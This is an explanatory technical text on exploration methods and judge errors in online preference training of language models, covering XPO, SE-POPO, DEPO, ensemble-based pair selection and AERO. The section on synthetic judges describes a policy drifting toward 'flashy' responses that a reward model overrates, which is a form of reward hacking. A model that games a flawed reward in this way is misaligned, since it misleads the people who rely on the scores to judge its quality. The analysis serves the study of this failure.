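### How pre-training supplies coverage

Language models usually begin preference training with much better coverage than a random policy. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pre-trained models cover good responses well on several tasks. Next-token prediction helps explain this, because it heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to text in its training data.

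The difference from REINFORCE is clearest when each response has its own logit. Next-token training then pushes a response's logit up by its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model. If a response makes up 10% of the data and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the push is about 0.1. REINFORCE would multiply its push by that one-in-a-million probability. Huang and colleagues note that, for linear softmax policies, the pre-training loss is convex, so it has no misleading plateaus, while average reward can have them.

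Next-token training also reduces the KL divergence from the training text to the model, so Chen and colleagues' inequality limits how much of that text the model can cover very poorly. But if the text contains few good answers to prompts like the user's, a low pre-training loss doesn't ensure that the model will produce such answers often enough for on-policy training to find them.

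## Generating comparisons in order to explore

A learner that can request new labels can choose which responses to compare based on what it would learn. In an earlier example, a pessimistic learner chose response A, which had won 731 of 1,000 comparisons with a standard answer, over response B, which had won its only one. An optimistic learner ranks responses by their highest plausible reward, so it tries B next. If B's reward is that high, the learner has found a better response. If B is worse than A, the learner soon finds out from the new labels. For example, if B wins only three of its first ten comparisons, its reward is at most 0.43 at 95% confidence, and the learner returns to A, whose estimated reward is 1.

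Nobody can calculate such a limit for every response a language model might write. Practical methods need a source of optimism that requires less computation, or another way to find informative comparisons.

### Optimism from one extra term

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues propose as a remedy for online DPO's failure to explore, adds a single term to the DPO loss. The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy. For a single prompt, if $\pi$ is the optimal policy for a reward $r$, then

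$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + V,$$

where $V=\beta\log Z$ is the highest value any policy can reach on the KL-penalised objective. Averaging over the reference policy's responses and rearranging gives

$$V - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The left side is how much the best policy would gain over the reference policy if $r$ were the true reward. On the right, only $\pi$ can change, so a larger promised gain means a lower average log-probability for the reference policy's responses. An optimistic learner looks for a reward that fits the labels and promises a large gain. XPO therefore chooses the policy that minimises

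$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the total loss over all comparisons so far, $\tilde y_i$ is the reference policy's response in round $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. With the opposite sign, the extra term is the supervised loss that some offline methods use for pessimism.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and labellers have compared only A and B. The labels show that B is one point better than A, but they contain no information about C. With $\beta=1$, these two policies fit the labels equally well:

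| Implied reward of C, relative to A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average log-probability of reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.212 | 0.009 | −0.41 |
| 6 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.779 | −1.85 |

XPO selects the second policy, which generates C most of the time, so labellers now see C. If C is really no better than A, it will lose half its comparisons with A, but the second policy predicts that it will lose only about one in 400. A single defeat raises the second policy's DPO loss by 5.3 more than the first policy's. With $\alpha=0.1$, that outweighs the bonus from about 37 rounds.

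The same mechanism solves the two-response problem in which online DPO gets stuck because the reference policy gives the better response only once in 268,000 attempts. The first comparison is almost certainly uninformative, so the bonus determines whether the learner uses the reference policy or the optimal policy. It favors the optimal policy, which almost never gives the worse response, and the learner finds the better response in the second round.

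### Why one response comes from the reference policy

In each XPO round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. Xie and colleagues justify this with an exact formula for the shortfall of a policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(\tilde y)-\log\pi^*(\tilde y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat g(y,\tilde y)-g(y,\tilde y)\big].$$

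Here $g$ is the true reward gap between two responses and $\hat g$ is the gap that $\pi$ implies. The first term is positive only if $\pi$ gives the reference responses a higher average log-probability than $\pi^*$ does. In that case an optimistic learner would have chosen $\pi^*$ instead, apart from the effects of noise, because $\pi^*$ also fits the labels. Any large shortfall must therefore come from the second term, which covers pairs with one response from each policy. XPO collects labels for these pairs, so the learner can't keep making large errors on them without contradicting the labels.

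If both responses came from the current policy, the policy could keep overrating a response. A policy that gives C 99.9% of the time would compare C with itself in nearly every round, and those comparisons wouldn't show whether C beats A. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses this way can fail when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their guarantee holds when the second response comes from the reference policy, and also when it comes from another fixed policy or an even mixture of all the policies so far.

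Each new policy may still be wrong about responses that earlier policies rarely wrote. Coverability, the best coverage that any one data source could give the whole policy class, limits how often this can happen. If the class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy, then after $T$ rounds the best policy XPO has trained has a shortfall of at most the order of

$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

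ignoring some logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the policies' implicit rewards. The reference policy's own coverage doesn't appear. In the two-response problem its worst ratio is about 268,000, but the coverability of the two candidate policies is at most 2. For a real network, nobody knows the coverability of the policies that training can reach, so the theorem explains when exploration should help without giving a usable number of labels.

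### Two related bonuses

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, explain why the promised gain needs a baseline. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparisons, so a learner that only sought a large $V$ could raise it without limit. They prevent this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed "calibration" policy. The bonus then lowers the likelihood of that policy's responses. XPO's bonus is the case where the calibration policy is the reference policy.

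Their method, VPO, draws both responses from the current policy. VPO is also the source of the pessimistic loss that Cen, a co-author, studied for linear rewards. For a linear reward with $d$ features and weights of length at most $C$, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds is of order $e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa dT}$, where $\kappa$ is the worst ratio of the calibration policy to the reference policy. With $C=1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and 3.6 billion for $\beta=0.05$. XPO's bound does not grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. In a simulation with ten responses, VPO lost slightly more reward than ordinary learning in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as is usual with exploration.

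Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive nearly the same loss, which they call SELM. They rewrite the gradient of the bonus as an average over the current policy's own responses, weighted by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. In this form, training lowers the probability of responses with low implicit rewards, and they argue that SELM therefore favours unseen text less indiscriminately than DPO does. But the rewritten gradient equals the original, which only lowers the likelihood of reference responses, so the rewriting adds no information about quality to the bonus.

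SELM raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 16.2 percentage points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains are measured against the starting models, so they include what iterative training achieves without an exploration bonus. SELM also replaces the reference policy after each round, which gradually weakens the KL penalty.

### Hard optimisation and nonsense

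XPO takes one extra line of code, but its theorem assumes that each update finds the best solution. Even for linear softmax policies, the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

The bonus also doesn't measure quality. Most strings that the reference policy almost never writes are nonsense, and lowering the likelihood of familiar text doesn't favour good answers over garbled ones. The KL penalty gives some protection, because a response that is rarer under the reference policy needs a larger implied reward to become likely. To take half the probability, a response needs an implied reward about $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ higher than that of the other responses. For a string with a reference probability of $10^{-100}$, that is 23 points with $\beta=0.1$ but only 2.3 points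 with $\beta=0.01$. The protection is therefore weakest when $\beta$ is small, which is when exploration is most valuable.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, XPO showed no sign of producing nonsense, but its gains were small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model to label the comparisons. XPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, XPO scored 27.2% and iterative DPO 24.9%. They warn that results can differ by three to four points between runs of the same method. A simpler method generates eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and trains on the best and worst. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard.

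### When rewards cover a wide range

The factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's guarantee is 7.4 for a reward range of 1 but about 485 million for a range of 10. Wide ranges are realistic for questions with one correct answer, because labellers prefer that answer almost every time.

The cause is that the logistic curve is nearly flat at large reward differences. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and a reference response has reward 0. Against the reference response, the first wins 99.995% of the time and the second 99.988%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 111,000 comparisons for each response. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. XPO's reference responses therefore become less informative as the policy improves.

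Xie and colleagues considered the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that an algorithm can avoid it. Their method makes two changes:

1. The bonus is the policy's predicted win rate against a "sampler", the policy that writes the second response. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so imagining a reward of 50 is hardly more attractive than imagining a reward of 10.
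2. The sampler stays fixed for an interval, and the policy trained in that interval then replaces it. The second response thus improves along with the policy.

The inner algorithm, with a fixed sampler, is called POPO, and the full version is SE-POPO. SE-POPO's guarantee depends on a lemma. If a response is at most one point better than the sampler's response, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win rate. POPO makes the shortfall in win rate small, so at the end of an interval the policy is either close to optimal or about a point better than its sampler. It can improve by a full point only about $R$ times, so the number of intervals, and with it the number of labels, grows polynomially with $R$.

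### A bonus for poorly covered comparisons

SE-POPO's bonus is an average over responses from the policy being trained, but practical versions estimate it from stored responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the stored responses cover too little for a reliable estimate. After a few unlucky labels, the policy may stop generating a promising kind of response, and the error may last for many rounds.

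Their method, DEPO, keeps track of which differences between responses past comparisons have tested. It represents each response by averaging the internal vectors of the frozen starting model and compressing the result to 512 numbers. If $\psi$ is the difference between two such representations, the uncertainty of the pair is

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

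where the sum runs over past comparisons, and $c$ and $\lambda$ are positive numbers that set the scale. This is the square root of a ridge leverage score, applied to pairs. DEPO adds $b$ to the predicted reward gap inside SE-POPO's bonus, so the policy benefits from writing responses in poorly tested directions.

The version they run is less direct, because sampling new responses to calculate the bonus would be slow. Instead, each stored sampler response $y'$ contributes $\sigma\big(\beta\log(\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')) + b\big)$. Training can't change $b$, so $b$ affects only how strongly the bonus pushes up that response's probability. If the response has an implicit reward of −2, a $b$ of 2 increases the slope of $\sigma$ from 0.105 to 0.25. If its implicit reward is 0, the same $b$ reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.105. In practice, the bonus therefore mainly protects uncertain responses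 that training has already made less likely. This addresses the stated problem, but it doesn't generally steer the policy towards unfamiliar text.

The theoretical advantage is also doubtful. With $d$ features, the exploration term in the usual bound grows as $d\sqrt T$. Zhang, Tang and colleagues prove an alternative bound whose main term is $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, where the average squared feature difference is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. The feature differences in their setting have length at most 1, so $\gamma$ is at most $1/d$ and the new term is at least $d\sqrt T$. Both bounds also grow exponentially with the reward scale.

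They compared four methods over three rounds, starting from the same kind of Llama 3 model that Xie and colleagues used. In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with labels from running its programs on test cases. The last column gives the share of medium-difficulty problems this model solved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on prompts like those in training | Spread of comparisons over feature directions (1 is even) | LiveCodeBench, medium |
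|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 0.73 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 0.75 | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 0.81 | 18.8% |

Readers can use the fourth column to check the mechanism as well as the outcome. DEPO's comparisons did cover modestly more directions. Most of the improvement in coding came from online training itself, since the starting model solved only 3.8% of the medium problems.

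The strength of the bonus matters as much as the choice of method. Doubling the bonus from DEPO's default reduced its win rate on general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% of DPO without a bonus. A tenth of the default strength gave 90.2%, also below DPO, although DEPO with such a weak bonus should be almost the same as DPO. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise.

In another test, drawing both responses from the current policy gave an average reward of 0.21, while pairing a response from the previous round's policy with one from the reference policy gave −2.63. This result supports Chen, Chen and colleagues' argument that reference responses become too easy to beat, although the test changed the source of both responses at once.

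### Comparisons designed in advance

Statisticians have long designed experiments by choosing the measurements that would leave the least uncertainty. Suppose one feature determines the reward and has values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The most informative distribution, called an optimal design, draws A half the time and C half the time, and never draws B, because A and C differ most in the feature and so comparing them gives the most precise estimate of its weight. Sampling from the reference policy, which gives A 90% of the time, would take about 8.5 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. With $d$ features, an optimal design minimizes the worst-case uncertainty about any response.

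In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues adapt this idea to preferences. Because comparisons show only differences between responses, they measure each response's features relative to an average for its prompt. They first find the best distribution over responses for each prompt, then choose how often to use each prompt, giving more weight to prompts whose responses vary in directions that other prompts leave untested.

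Training takes two rounds of DPO. In each round, half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from the fixed design. The design half of the first round measures every direction well enough that the resulting policy covers the optimal one. In the second round, the on-policy half then provides precise information about the responses the optimal policy would give. For an error of $\varepsilon$, each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $R$ limits the distance between the parameters of the reference and optimal policies. (Constants and logarithms are left out, and $\varepsilon$ must be below about $1/d$.)

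The requirement no longer depends on the reference policy's coverage. With 100 features and $R=20$, ordinary on-policy DPO could need a first batch of about 19 billion comparisons. The formula for the designed version gives 400 million per round for an error of 0.01, although the two results measure error differently. The design also stays fixed between rounds, unlike the exploration policy in the uncertainty-seeking method of Xiong and colleagues.

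The design is computationally demanding because it requires a separate optimisation for every prompt, over all possible responses. Kim and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided, and they did not test the design in their experiments. Nonsense is also a bigger problem than with XPO. The design chooses responses without regard to reward or plausibility, so it would select garbled text for labelling if that text had extreme features.

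### Letting an ensemble choose the pair

One can avoid both problems by letting the current policy write several plausible responses and choosing carefully which two to label. In the largest test of this approach, Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts in subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics.

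For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which all take the same internal vector from the reward model as input, predicts the probability that the first response in each pair wins. The system requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would add little information even though the outcome is uncertain. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

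The networks all train on the same labels, but their predictions must differ where data are missing. Each network therefore adds a trainable part to a fixed random part. Training on the labels makes the trainable parts correct for the random ones, so the predictions converge on pairs similar to the labeled ones but still differ on unfamiliar pairs. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

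One example prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The choice is sensible, but Asghari and colleagues produced it with the ensemble's initial weights. Before training, the ensemble's disagreement can reflect only how differently the model represents two responses, so the example doesn't show what the ensemble learns from labels.

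### Separating exploration from online updates

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of the training:

| Version | When training updates the policy | Which pairs receive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels are in | Random pairs from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Random pairs from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Random pairs from the current policy |
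| Exploring | After every 64 labels | The pair with most disagreement among sixteen responses |

The exploring version reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline version did with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times.

The tenfold saving comes from several changes. The online version already did much better than the offline one, and exploration improved on it further. Only the step from online to exploration isolates the choice of pair, apart from a larger final layer in the exploring version's reward model, which didn't help the other versions. Besides using fresh labels, the online version trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, including responses to extra prompts that nobody labels, and it uses an "affirmative nudge".

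The nudge prevents a collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods, whose performance improved for a while and then fell sharply. For each pair, training pushes a response up or down by its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If one response has a 60% chance, its push is $+0.1$ and the other's is $-0.1$. The nudge adds a small positive number to both, so a nudge of 0.02 makes them $+0.12$ and $-0.08$. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

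A plausible explanation is that pushing a response's probability down frees probability that may go to untested text, as in likelihood displacement. The nudge makes the total push positive, which keeps more probability on the responses the policy has just written. XPO's bonus instead lowers the likelihood of familiar responses. The DeepMind system can stay close to familiar text because it explores by choosing pairs, not by changing what the policy writes.

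The method's main limitation is that it can only select from the responses it samples. If a good response appears once in 268,000 attempts, sixteen draws include it about 0.006% of the time, and selection cannot help in the remaining cases. The method needs fewer labels but does not save computation, since it generates 32 responses for every label, counting those for the extra unlabelled prompts.

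### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from runs with at most 200,000 labels. They fitted each version's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and extended both curves. For the offline version, the projection goes 5,000 times beyond the data.

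Small changes in the fit would considerably change the estimated gain at a million labels. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exploring curve's exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline curve's. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

All the labels came from a simulator, so the measured gain might not hold with human labels. The simulator is a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. It scores both responses and samples a winner from the Bradley-Terry model. People are less consistent, and may find the pairs an ensemble disagrees on unusually hard to judge. The same simulator measured the final win rates, so any simulator error that the policy learned to exploit would count as an improvement.

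### Questions the user has already answered

Disagreement within a reward model can also be a poor guide to how much we will learn from a particular person's next answer. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose past choices show how much clarity they will give up for accuracy. The reward model's predictions may disagree about a new pair of responses even though those choices already show which one the programmer would prefer.

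MPG-DPO uses automatic checks that take little compute to score responses on separate qualities, such as correctness and cost. Each past choice shows a combination of gains and losses that the user accepted, and the method assumes that the user would also accept sums and multiples of these combinations. If a response is worse than another by this standard with high confidence, the method discards it without requesting a label. It then requests a label for two of the remaining responses that involve a trade-off that past choices don't settle.

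Under assumptions about how clearly worse the discarded responses are, the number of wasted questions grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total. This guarantee covers only the qualities that the automatic checks measure, so the method may discard a response that the user would have preferred for some other quality, such as tone.

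## Errors of synthetic judges on new responses

On-policy training produces more responses than people can label, so a reward model or a language-model judge usually labels most of them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* assumes an exact labeller in its proof of fast convergence. But synthetic judges make mistakes, and they are likely to make more on responses unlike those they learned from.

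### The judge's own coverage

Like a policy, a judge has a coverage problem because its errors on rare responses matter more once a policy makes those responses common. Sampling from the current policy keeps the training responses close to the policy but moves them away from the data the judge was trained on.

More labels on old responses may not fix a judge's errors on new ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. The version that best fits preferences on the old responses then differs from the one that best fits preferences on the new responses, even with unlimited data.

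Suppose each response is good, weak or flashy, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The judge scores good and weak responses correctly but gives flashy ones a 3. The starting policy rarely writes flashy responses, so when two of its responses are of different kinds, the judge picks the better one 95% of the time. In each round, the policy generates new responses, the judge scores them, and training finds the exact optimum for those scores with $\beta=1$ and a KL penalty towards the latest policy.

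| Policy | Good | Weak | Flashy | Average score from the judge | Average true reward | Judge's accuracy on this policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.4% | 49.4% | 1.3% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 95% |
| After round 1 | 64.0% | 23.5% | 12.4% | 1.01 | 0.52 | 58% |
| After round 2 | 38.9% | 5.3% | 55.9% | 2.06 | −0.17 | 8% |

The first round improves the policy slightly, because good responses replace weak ones. In the second, flashy responses take over. A developer who tested the judge only on the old responses would still measure 95% accuracy. The failure doesn't require resetting the reference policy, since a fixed reference with $\beta=0.5$ leads to the same final policy.

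Real reward models make errors of this kind. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of its time, chose correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, reached 78.9% but requires far more computation.

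### Random noise and systematic bias

Given their true rewards, a good response should beat a flashy one 88% of the time. If labellers flip 30% of their labels at random, the good response still wins 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such labels favours it 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 99.9% of the time. But if a biased labeller picks the good response only 40% of the time, the majority favours it 25% of the time with 11 labels and 2% with 101, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

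Random flips do have a lasting effect, because they make preferences look weaker than they are. In this case the estimated reward gap would approach 0.63 instead of 2. If the flip rate $\epsilon$ is known, a method called robust DPO can correct for it. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it replaces the loss on each pair with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon},$$

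where $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the DPO loss with $y_w$ as the winner. On average, this equals the loss on the unflipped labels. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the labels contain no information and the formula breaks down.

The guide says that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a flip rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, and notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A single flip rate therefore describes real labels poorly. The estimates also depend on what counts as noise, since the worse response sometimes wins even under the Bradley-Terry model.

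Reward models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted some of the labels and measured accuracy on the RewardBench test, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with 25% of the labels corrupted, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with 100%.

Results are more mixed for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) usually found little loss from replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20% to 30% noise and no harmless level. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well when 60% of the answers were random wrong numbers, but at 90% it did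 worse than training on a single correct example. Random wrong answers may be fairly harmless because the model seldom produces them, so training seldom rewards them.

Human annotators can share a bias too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest as a hypothesis to test that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, but they have not measured the effect. Checks on how often annotators agree would not detect such a shift. The problem is more basic with a single synthetic judge, because every label comes from the same model, which tends to repeat the same mistake when asked again.

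### Retraining the reward model on new responses

If someone can label the new responses correctly, retraining the reward model on them helps considerably. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy generated responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled them in place of people. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these labels, then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

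In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, versions that restarted the policy from the original model stayed above zero even at such distances. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked best, but one trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. That was no more data than in the first round, so the benefit can't come only from a larger training set.

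Retraining did not fully remove the problem. Gains were small after the third round, and a gap between the learned and gold scores remained. Policies that had already gone wrong were also hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, partly because the policy's responses had become less varied. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, though it discards earlier progress.

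Restarting the policy may matter less if the reward model keeps up with it. The online version tested by Asghari and colleagues never restarts the policy but updates the reward model after every batch of labels, and it beat offline training with the help of the affirmative nudge. They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive.

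Retraining can also entrench errors, even with accurate labels. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies reward models that are too simple to score every response correctly. The responses that dominate such a model's training data determine which ones it scores wrongly. Because the policy generates those training responses, it influences its own future rewards, and ordinary training doesn't account for this influence.

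Their correction adds a term to each response's reward. In the simplest case, where the reward model learns from numerical scores, the term is proportional to

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the true reward. It lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones, especially where retraining would easily change the score. In a ten-dimensional simulation with a small neural reward model, ordinary training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected version converged on it. Giving the reward model more capacity also substantially improved ordinary training.

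Nobody knows $U$ for a real response, so they also tested a version that uses the reward model's most recent change instead. If retraining has lowered a response's predicted lead over a reference response, this version treats the response as overrated. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps with each version and compared the results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Excluding ties, the practical version won 54.6% of comparisons with ordinary training. A version that obtained the size of each error from the trusted labeller won 63.2%, but ordinary training did not have that information when choosing responses.

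### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to adapt the reward model when no new labels are available. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving each pair the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and the reference policy wrote the data. The reward model then focuses on old pairs that resemble what the policy writes now. But a pair of responses that are each 80 times as likely as before would count 6,400 times, so a few pairs could dominate the fit.

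On TL;DR summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, two such retrainings raised the win rate from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. The weights may not be the main reason for the gain. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so the weight of a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times as likely changes by only about 10%. They also moved the KL reference to the latest policy at each retraining. In a single-seed comparison, moving the reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

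They also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on new responses with synthetic labels. It averaged 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, although its results varied widely between seeds, and it did worse than PPO in two of three other comparisons. This makes sense if the synthetic labels come from the old reward model's predictions, because they then contain no new information about people's preferences.

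### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model writes and judges the responses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on examples of judging and step-by-step reasoning. The model then generates and judges candidate steps, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the next model, which repeats the process.

A version analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes clear what such a loop can do. A response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If each round finds the exact optimum with a KL penalty towards the latest policy, then

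$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the correct answer starts at 60% and a wrong one at 40%, the correct answer rises to 69% and then 84%. If the correct answer starts at 40%, it falls to 31% and then 16%. The loop amplifies whichever answer already has the higher probability, which is useful only when the model is right more often than not.

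In experiments, these loops fail over longer training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared rewards based on correct answers with two self-generated rewards on 1,024 problems. Training collapsed when the reward was the model's own certainty. When the reward was based on the majority answer among the model's samples, it rose sharply and performance then dropped.

Self-judging can also stall training. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the chosen and rejected responses become more and more alike, until the DPO gradient nearly vanishes. Its remedy includes scoring responses from the original model alongside new ones, which keeps the chosen and rejected responses different.

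### Spending trusted labels where judges disagree

A weaker judge can label most responses if something identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. Xu and colleagues add a layer to their reward model that measures how far a pair's features are from the training data, much like the ridge leverage score. They send unfamiliar pairs to a stronger language-model judge, but not familiar pairs that are nearly tied, because a better judge can't change the fact that the two responses are about equally preferred. For the same number of calls to the stronger judge, choosing pairs this way improved accuracy more than choosing them at random.

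Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement within an ensemble to divide prompts between an expensive labeller, called the oracle, and the ensemble itself. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small networks on a shared encoder each vote for the best response to each prompt. Vote entropy measures how divided they are, from 0 if all agree to 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.
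3. A statistical rule splits the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement, without a fixed quota.
4. For high-disagreement prompts, the oracle labels a pair whose outcome the networks predict differently. For the rest, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The method drops pairs that the individual networks consider nearly even.
5. DPO trains the policy on both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the oracle's.

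The last restriction prevents the ensemble from being trained on its own errors. The oracle labels everything for the first eight rounds, because the networks' votes are uninformative before the networks have been trained on any data.

The table compares AERO with online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also explores with an ensemble. It gives the final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the number of oracle labels.

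| Starting model | AERO | SEA | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 15.3% (31,500) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO clearly saves labels, but it improves on SEA's quality only for the Qwen model. On another test, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter versions scored too close to one another and to the starting model to tell apart. Disagreement seems to be a useful signal, because the average win rate was lower at every label budget when Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random.

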